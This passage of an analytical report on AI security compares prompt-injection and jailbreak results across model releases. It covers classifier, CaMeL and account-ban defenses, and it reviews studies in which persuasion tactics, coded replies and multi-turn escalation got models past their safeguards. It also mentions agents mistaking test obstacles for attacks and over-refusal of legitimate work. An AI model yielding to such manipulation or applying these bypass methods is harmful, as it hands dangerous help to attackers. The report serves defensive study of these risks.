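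Some of the attacks on these benchmarks exploit unclear rules or the target's incompetence. In one, the target was told not to use certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Another attack asked for a deeply nested data structure to try to make the target lose count of its brackets. Fixing such failures makes a model more reliable, but is little evidence of whether it can resist manipulation.

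### Tests that OpenAI did not design

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports separate figures for the three GPT-5.6 models, taken from an August update to the system card. It notes that the results come from OpenAI's own framework and that independent testing is still necessary. An outside comparison already existed, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The success rates Schneier (2026) quotes from it in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* rank the three models in the reverse of the order in OpenAI's results.

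| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average per attempt | Indirect injection benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but the models should rank in the same order if both tests capture the same kind of resistance. Luna is slightly the safest of the three against OpenAI's attacker, but on the other benchmark, attackers break it more than twice as often as they break Sol. Noise might explain the small differences in the first column, but not those in the second. Since all three models had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, one likely explanation is that they learned to resist GPT-Red about equally well, and that the larger models were better at handling attacks from elsewhere.

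On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, barely better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, although OpenAI's tests had shown a clear gain at every step. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners, so some of the benefit may have come earlier. (OpenAI's paper dates their first use to GPT-5.2, and its announcement to GPT-5.3.) Even so, if the training worked as well against outside attackers as it did against GPT-Red, the first release to use the full GPT-Red should have improved more.

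Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did far better on this benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even a single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 3.1%. The largest published self-play run therefore did not produce the most resistant model. Anthropic may have its own methods for training against attackers, or its lead may come from something else, and these figures don't show which. They are evidence only against the view that the scale of self-play determines which model is most resistant.

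OpenAI's next flagship improved on both kinds of test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, and resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. Gray Swan, the company behind the public competitions, tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 rounds. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. (This is higher than the 20.0% that Schneier quotes for Sol, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the test.)

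GPT-Red's success rate fell 18-fold, while outside attackers' rate fell about threefold. A threefold drop between consecutive flagships is real progress, and the best sign so far that the approach helps against attackers other than OpenAI's own. Part of the drop may have come from other protections, since Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. But judged only by GPT-Red's results, Astra would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

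Newer human attacks support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the late-2025 competition, but attacks collected in early 2026 broke it in about a quarter of cases. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one covers more tasks, including coding and using a computer's screen and mouse. Still, the result is consistent with old attacks ceasing to work faster than models become secure.

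OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, soon afterwards. They scored 97.13% and 95.80% respectively for resistance to indirect attacks, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news article on the release, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Sol's score is a small gain. Luna's is a slight decline from the 97.06% implied by the August figures, unless OpenAI made the test harder in between. Most of Astra's improvement had evidently not reached these more widely used models.

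Companies' defenses are hard to compare because each company publishes different results. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of use and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, so outsiders assessing Gemini had to rely on tests such as Gray Swan's competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to break.

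Some outside evidence is encouraging. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, discusses an email agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. He thinks the training is making such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

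A rough calculation supports his caution. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/6,000, or 0.05%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A more skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts.

### Jailbreaks and long conversations

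Most of the figures so far concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks that use images. Jailbreaks and long conversations also give an attacker the most room to build a false identity, offer reasons and wear down objections. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in a web page has learned a fairly simple rule about who is entitled to give orders. In a jailbreak, the request comes from the user, who is entitled to ask for things, so the model has to judge what the user really wants.

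OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks separately, without the filters that protect the public version. Attackers such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of hard prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. A second test used attackers that could talk with the model over several turns and change strategy based on its answers. OpenAI says these attackers were also new to the model and quite different from the ones in its training.

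In the second test, a model given n attempts passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. 鲍 reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests, and that GPT-6 Sol and Luna beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts. The multi-turn attackers were new to the models, so these results are better evidence than another round against GPT-Red would be. However, OpenAI chose these attackers and built them during its own red-teaming.

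The gains did not last through the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card for OpenAI's November models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the company found regressions in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI responded by adjusting how the models handle high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz reads this as only partly making up for the loss.

SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, saw something similar when it tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before the release. One early version lacked the separate classifiers that normally screen conversations about biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version rarely refused in a test that asks for help evading biosecurity screening, although a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had performed better.

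SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it got access, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The new version without classifiers refused every request on the test. Versions with all production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably never have encountered the fault. But an outside tester exposed it just by asking direct questions. A model can evidently lack resistance that its predecessor acquired in training, so developers have to check for it in each new model.

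The problem was fixed within a week or so, which supports the view that defenders can keep pace. A developer that finds a weakness before release can retrain the model, while an attacker who relied on that weakness has to start again. How well this works depends on someone finding the weakness in time, and in this case it was not OpenAI's automated attacker that found it.

### Counting what the model refuses

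A model can score well on all these tests by being unhelpful, which developers call over-refusal. Llama 2 resisted strong attackers partly in this way, and a model that declined every borderline request or abandoned a task at the first strange sentence would look very secure. To know whether training has made a model better at telling attacks from honest requests, evaluators also have to measure its success on harmless work.

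In self-play on prompt injection, the defender is rewarded for finishing its task, which directly discourages over-refusal. The scoring in the jailbreak exercises does not discourage it, because a refusal always gets the lowest possible harm score, so the rest of the model's training has to keep it helpful. Over-refusal is most serious as a problem for jailbreaks, the kind of attack on which GPT-Red has trained least.

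Wallace and colleagues say in their announcement that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests by default. They tested this with purpose-built tasks but published no rates, so the claim is hard to weigh against the detailed attack figures. OpenAI provides more evidence for GPT-6 Astra, in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. If that holds in ordinary use, Astra's added resistance did not come from general overcaution.

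There are signs, though, that defenders are keeping pace partly by refusing more requests. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as a possible high risk. This limits the loss of usefulness to a smaller group, some of whom will be innocent. The adjustment to GPT-6.2 after its jailbreak regressions presumably also made it refuse more, at least on dangerous subjects.

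Agents can mistake ordinary obstacles or warnings for attacks. Refusal tests may miss this error, because a test that counts only successful attacks would record it as caution. 鲍 reports that as the GPT-6 models became better at recognizing when they were in a test, they sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for prompt injections. An agent that makes the same mistake at work might ignore a genuine warning because it arrived in a file or an error message.

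### Whether each round makes the next one better

Wallace and colleagues hope that self-play will become a "flywheel", in which training against a more robust model improves the attacker, and the improved attacker produces better training data for the next model, making it more robust still. The controlled experiments show such a cycle within a single training run. The evidence for one across releases is that OpenAI's models have become harder for its own attackers to break, and that one outside benchmark showed a large improvement.

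A stronger defender can also stop the cycle by making the attacker's rewards too sparse. GPT-6 Astra now resists 99.99% of the direct attacks in OpenAI's test, which leaves an attacker very few successes to learn from. OpenAI can reduce this problem by keeping weaker defenders in the pool and letting the attacker revise its drafts, and a new attacker may find better attacks than the one used in the test. But the 99.99% score could mean either that the model has become secure or that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

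Gray Swan's results suggest that there were still new attacks to find. Human attacks had a good chance of breaking Astra in some scenarios, even though GPT-Red's indirect attacks failed 99.79% of the time. A stalled attacker lacks examples like these, and OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. Training the attacker and defender against each other can then progress only as fast as people outside that process find new attacks.

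## The view that protection has to sit outside the model

The vending-machine agent that Wallace and colleagues attacked cut a price to $0.50 because it believed a forged message. If the shop's software had rejected any price below cost, the attacker would have gained nothing even if the agent believed the message. Supporters of the fourth view want this kind of protection. They expect that some message will always persuade a model, as Wolf and colleagues tried to prove, so they prefer to limit what a persuaded model can output or do.

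Anthropic has publicly adopted much of this view. In explaining the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, it writes that it suspects no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow, so that each one unlocks only a little, or take a lot of resources to find, and to monitor for any that succeed.

The main worry is a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works only on an occasional question would not get that person far.

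### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier here is a separate model that reads a conversation and decides whether to block it. The academic detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke had to recognize malicious instructions on any subject. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic only had to recognize restricted information about a few kinds of weapon. That information is equally dangerous whatever reason the attacker gives for wanting it, so a classifier that checks the reply can ignore the reason.

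Training starts from a "constitution", which lists allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model not trained to refuse writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer then translates and paraphrases these examples, applies known jailbreak techniques to them, and uses an automated attacker to write new attacks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the lists and generate new training data.

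One classifier screens what the user sends. Another scores the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop the reply partway through.

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to work only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

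That version refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers for practical use and tested them automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of training. The model refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The often-quoted hours of human testing were spent on the earlier system, not the one with this small increase in refusals.

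### What the 2026 version changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the reply. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply in the context of the conversation. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

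They then reduced the computation needed by adding a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage doesn't block anything, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version it is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a weighted average of the two stages' scores determines whether the reply is blocked.

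In the table below, a serious break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
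| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The original design added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, while the final one adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks were rare. Even if the final version were no better than the original design, 198,000 independent attempts would produce at most one serious break about 12% of the time. Refusals also improved less than a comparison with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper suggests, since the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in this study.

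Automated search has also beaten classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can make a classifier miss fewer attacks by having it also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and says Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a much larger margin for cybersecurity than any earlier model.

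Amazon researchers nevertheless got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the model's unusual abilities.

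Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls by June 30. A developer can evidently repair a defense outside the model in weeks. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and a developer who responds to every reported bypass this way will gradually block more legitimate work.

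Blocking was even broader in biology. When Fable 5 launched, the system blocked almost all biology questions and had a less capable model answer them instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

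Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. An average refusal rate over all traffic would hide most of this disruption, because it mainly affects people who work in the restricted field.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Classifiers still have to recognize bad text. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to keep an AI agent's actions safe even when nobody recognizes the attack (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Nasr and colleagues left this type of agent out of their study because it plans before reading untrusted text.

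Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague the report mentioned in some meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a short program: open the notes, find the colleague's address and the name of the report, fetch the file and send it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address and the file name. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
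3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin and with who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy may allow a confidential file to go only to people who already have access to it.

Instructions that an attacker plants in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them. They could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Separating the two models, as Willison proposed in 2023, doesn't prevent that by itself. CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check, so the software would stop the email or ask the user to approve it.

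The guarantee is stronger than any evidence from attack success rates because it also covers attacks the researchers didn't try. But it holds only if the policy is right and the software has no bugs. If the policy requires approval too often, users may also learn to click "yes" without reading.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo while providing its guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues measured a much larger loss with two of the filters, which nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. CaMeL loses the most on tasks where the agent's actions depend on something it must read first. If a user asks an assistant to carry out whatever an email requests, the privileged model can't write the program in advance, and letting the email's contents determine the program would remove the protection.

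CaMeL protects an agent's actions but not what the agent tells its user. A poisoned web page can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and a user who believes the summary may act on it. It also does not defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy.

### Making failed tries expensive

Companies can also limit how often an attacker gets to try. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, says the company rates requests by risk, mainly in biology and chemistry. A business whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the business loses access. Businesses can attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off everyone else.

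The results of Cunningham and colleagues can be used to make a rough estimate of how much protection account bans add. Their final system had one serious break in about 198,000 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 198,000 chance of success, an attacker needs about 137,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. The table shows what happens if the company closes an account after a fixed number of failed attempts.

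| Tries allowed per account | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Rises with every try | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 137 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 1,370 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 13,700 |

If each new account cost $5, for example to buy a phone number, a limit of ten tries per account would make an attacker spend nearly $69,000 on accounts alone. Opening thousands of accounts would also make the attacker easier to notice.

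The same limit does little for a weak defense. If each try had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries on the first account. Many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested were this weak or weaker, since a typical successful search needed only a few dozen queries. Bans therefore work best when added to a classifier that already stops nearly every attack.

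The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, costing roughly $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, costing roughly $210. At those prices, the number of queries alone would deter hardly anyone. But the tests against OpenAI ran on accounts exempt from bans, and the institute notes that OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after repeated flags. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

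The calculation may not hold for real attackers. They can carry lessons from one account to the next, or practice on a similar system first, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine. Only attempts that the company detects count toward a ban. A seven-day warning period is also long for an automated search, although OpenAI says it may block an individual user outright when it is confident of a violation.

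A blocked user may also open a new account. OpenAI's guide says its blocks are effective only if businesses prevent this, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may ban a person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

Suspending an account can't take back an answer the model has already given. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that some of the people who asked received step-by-step guides before OpenAI suspended the accounts.

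### How long experts need

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including those with classifiers and monitoring. When it compared two systems, experts jailbroke one in 10 minutes by reusing a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new method for the other, which took more than seven hours. UK AISI expects a novice would have taken far longer. The comparison covers only two systems and biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't establish a general trend.

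Later results on cyber misuse show no clear rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

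Anthropic's classifiers seem to have made jailbreaking even harder for the weapons they cover. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the only serious break of the final system took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside that study did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The institute's attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

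Inventing an attack may take months, but running it again may take an afternoon. So the time to a first jailbreak is a good measure of protection only while the method stays secret or the developer can repair the weakness.

### What a successful jailbreak yields

A jailbroken model might be of little use to an attacker if the jailbreak made its answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Developers might hope that stronger defenses will force attackers to use more elaborate jailbreaks, which would make the answers even worse.

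*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how 28 jailbreaks affected accuracy on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore often do better to jailbreak the strongest model than to use a weaker one normally.

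Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. The benchmarks were all multiple-choice, so they are weaker evidence about long projects, in which one mistake can spoil everything after it. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40%.

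That loss may not occur in other kinds of agent work. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 supported long cyberattack tasks and did not seem to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks. Developers would be unwise to rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers for protection, particularly with their strongest models.

### Where outside protection runs out

Classifiers cover only the subjects their developers have chosen. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and social engineering without malware as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A narrow classifier is easier to build for a subject with few legitimate uses. Persuasive writing has a great many, and a message that tricks an employee can look much like an ordinary business email.

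An attacker can also choose a different model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. The cost was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, it was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one limited to cyber misuse.

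The $14,000 figure applies only to FAR.AI's own tools, used without much skill. The UK institute did much more research, then spent far less on queries to attack other versions of both companies' safeguards. But the difference between models is large, and strong protection on two models does little to stop someone who can get similar help from a third. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defense that other developers already use.

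Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the classifiers and monitoring around it, and the developer has no account to ban. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Outside protection can therefore keep a new ability from attackers only until open-weight models acquire it. UK AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the ability themselves and prepare for others to have it. In cybersecurity, for example, companies could use a new model to find and repair flaws in their software before an open model lets anyone search for the same flaws. They would have four to seven months to do this, based on the lag UK AISI has measured on cyber tasks.

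## How much of an attack's success comes from persuasion

In most automated attacks, the attacker gives the target reasons or a role, tries many versions, learns from refusals, and sometimes disguises where its text comes from. If persuasion accounts for most of the success, attackers should get stronger as models become more socially skilled, and developers will struggle to remove the weakness because a useful model has to respond to good reasons. If search or forged formatting accounts for most of it, specific fixes such as limiting repeated tries or training models to check the source of a text may be enough.

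### Rewriting requests with techniques from social science

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields and grouped them into 13 strategies. Some techniques are honest, such as citing evidence, while others involve threats or false promises. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to rewrite a harmful request using whichever technique they named. The resulting attack, PAP, is one of the four that Panfilov and colleagues later used. Within ten tries, it succeeded more than 92% of the time against Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

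Those targets are now old, and the 92% reflects more than persuasion. The attacker could try a different technique on each attempt, and for this test the researchers had trained it on rewrites that had already worked.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) compared plain requests with persuasive ones on six open models. An uncensored model rewrote each of the 520 AdvBench requests seven times, using a different classic principle of influence each time. The persuasive attack counted as successful if any of the seven versions worked, so it had seven tries at each request, compared with one for the plain version.

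The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N helps correct for repeated tries by giving the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds. If p is the average success rate of the plain requests and N is seven, the formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate of seven independent plain tries, because differences in difficulty between requests can only lower the actual rate.

| Target | Plain request, one try | Ceiling for seven plain tries | Seven persuasive rewrites | PAIR |
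|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% | 67.1% |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the rewrites did at least twice as well as repetition alone could have. On the other three models, repetition might explain the whole gain. The results on the first three models show only that rewriting helps, rather than persuasion specifically, because nobody tested seven neutral rewrites, which might also have helped.

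### Prompts that differ only in the persuasion

Psychologists usually deal with this problem by pairing each persuasive message with a control. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Call Me A Jerk*, testing GPT-4o mini on two kinds of request it is supposed to refuse: for an insult and for instructions for making a restricted drug. They used the principles of influence described by their co-author, the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). In the authority prompt, for example, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had given an assurance that the model would help. In the control, the user attributed the same assurance to someone who knew nothing about AI.

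Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The gain was about the same for both kinds of request. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* reports increases from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance and prompt, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. These rates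 include partial answers that left out key quantities or temperatures, so they overstate how often a user would have got working instructions.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive prompt | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
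| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The matched pairs are good evidence that persuasion has some effect. But compliance also varied by up to 38 points among the controls, none of which was meant to persuade. The control for commitment was just the bare question, and it got 47% compliance. Four of the seven persuasive prompts, those using authority, liking, reciprocity and unity as worded in this study, did worse than that. The control for scarcity presented the request as data sent to a piece of software, and 54% of those requests succeeded without any time pressure. Ordinary choices of setting and format can evidently matter as much as the persuasive element.

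Commitment had the largest effect, but this may also have another explanation. In the persuasive version, the model first answered an easier question on a related subject, so the conversation already contained an example of it complying. Models tend to continue patterns in their input, which Crescendo also exploits. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested commitment only as wording within a single message, and it ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on every model. The earlier answer probably contributes more to the effect than the appeal to consistency. Excluding commitment, the average gain in the 2026 study is about 12 points.

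Some of the results do look like social persuasion. Meincke and Shapiro said in an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) that models complied more often when told that a survey of people favored complying. Citing a survey of AIs had no effect, although the two messages would have had nearly the same form. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes a request for a steroid that Claude Haiku 4.5 granted 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% when it came from "your sister". Neither search nor forged formatting can explain this difference.

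The gain from persuasion fell from 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. That may mean newer models resist persuasion better, but the earlier study also used an easier request and a model that didn't reason before answering. The newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. According to Dolan, compliance fell sharply when a model detected a tactic, so the researchers had to hide the time pressure among routine details. Crude persuasion therefore seems to be becoming less effective, but attackers who can disguise their persuasion may still benefit from it.

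These numbers are hard to apply to the attacks that worry developers most. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, and a small push can change the outcome most on requests like these. The study can't show whether the same push would matter for a request that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000. An attacker can also repeat a request without using persuasion. If every request were equally hard, two tries without persuasion would succeed at least once 58% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one try with persuasion. The real figure for two tries would be lower because the requests were not equally hard.

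### Reasoning models that plan a conversation

Meincke and colleagues used fixed prompts, whereas a capable attacker can choose its tactics and change them during a conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues tested four such attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They ran each one in conversations with nine target models, using 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poisons and weapons.

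The attacker's instructions contained the harmful request, guidance on long conversations and refusals, and suggestions for persuasive strategies. Every conversation opened with a simple greeting and ran for ten turns, with no further human help. The attacker planned in a scratchpad that the target couldn't see. Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each of the 25,200 replies from 0 to 5. Gemini and Grok were also among the targets, so they sometimes graded their own replies. A reply earned a 5 only if it gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges' averages.

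The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. With 36 pairings and ten turns each, every request had 360 chances to succeed, so the rate is a poor guide to how a typical conversation went. The share of replies with a top score ranged from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime.

Success rates varied widely by both attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 fully succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. By target, the rate was 90% against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, 34% against o4-mini and 2.86%, or two requests, against Claude 4 Sonnet.

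Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the attackers, labeled the tactics in the attackers' messages. About 85% contained flattery or attempts to build rapport, 69% presented the request as education or research, and 66% used a hypothetical situation. The attackers' instructions had suggested most of these tactics, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond them, so the percentages show that the attackers followed instructions. The percentages don't show why attacks succeeded, because they cover failed messages as well as successful ones.

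As a control, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.6 for every target, and even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest, gave an answer with the top harm score to only three requests. So the conversations clearly made a difference. But they differed from the direct requests in several ways at once, including gradual escalation, many more chances to succeed, and an attacker that could respond to what the target said.

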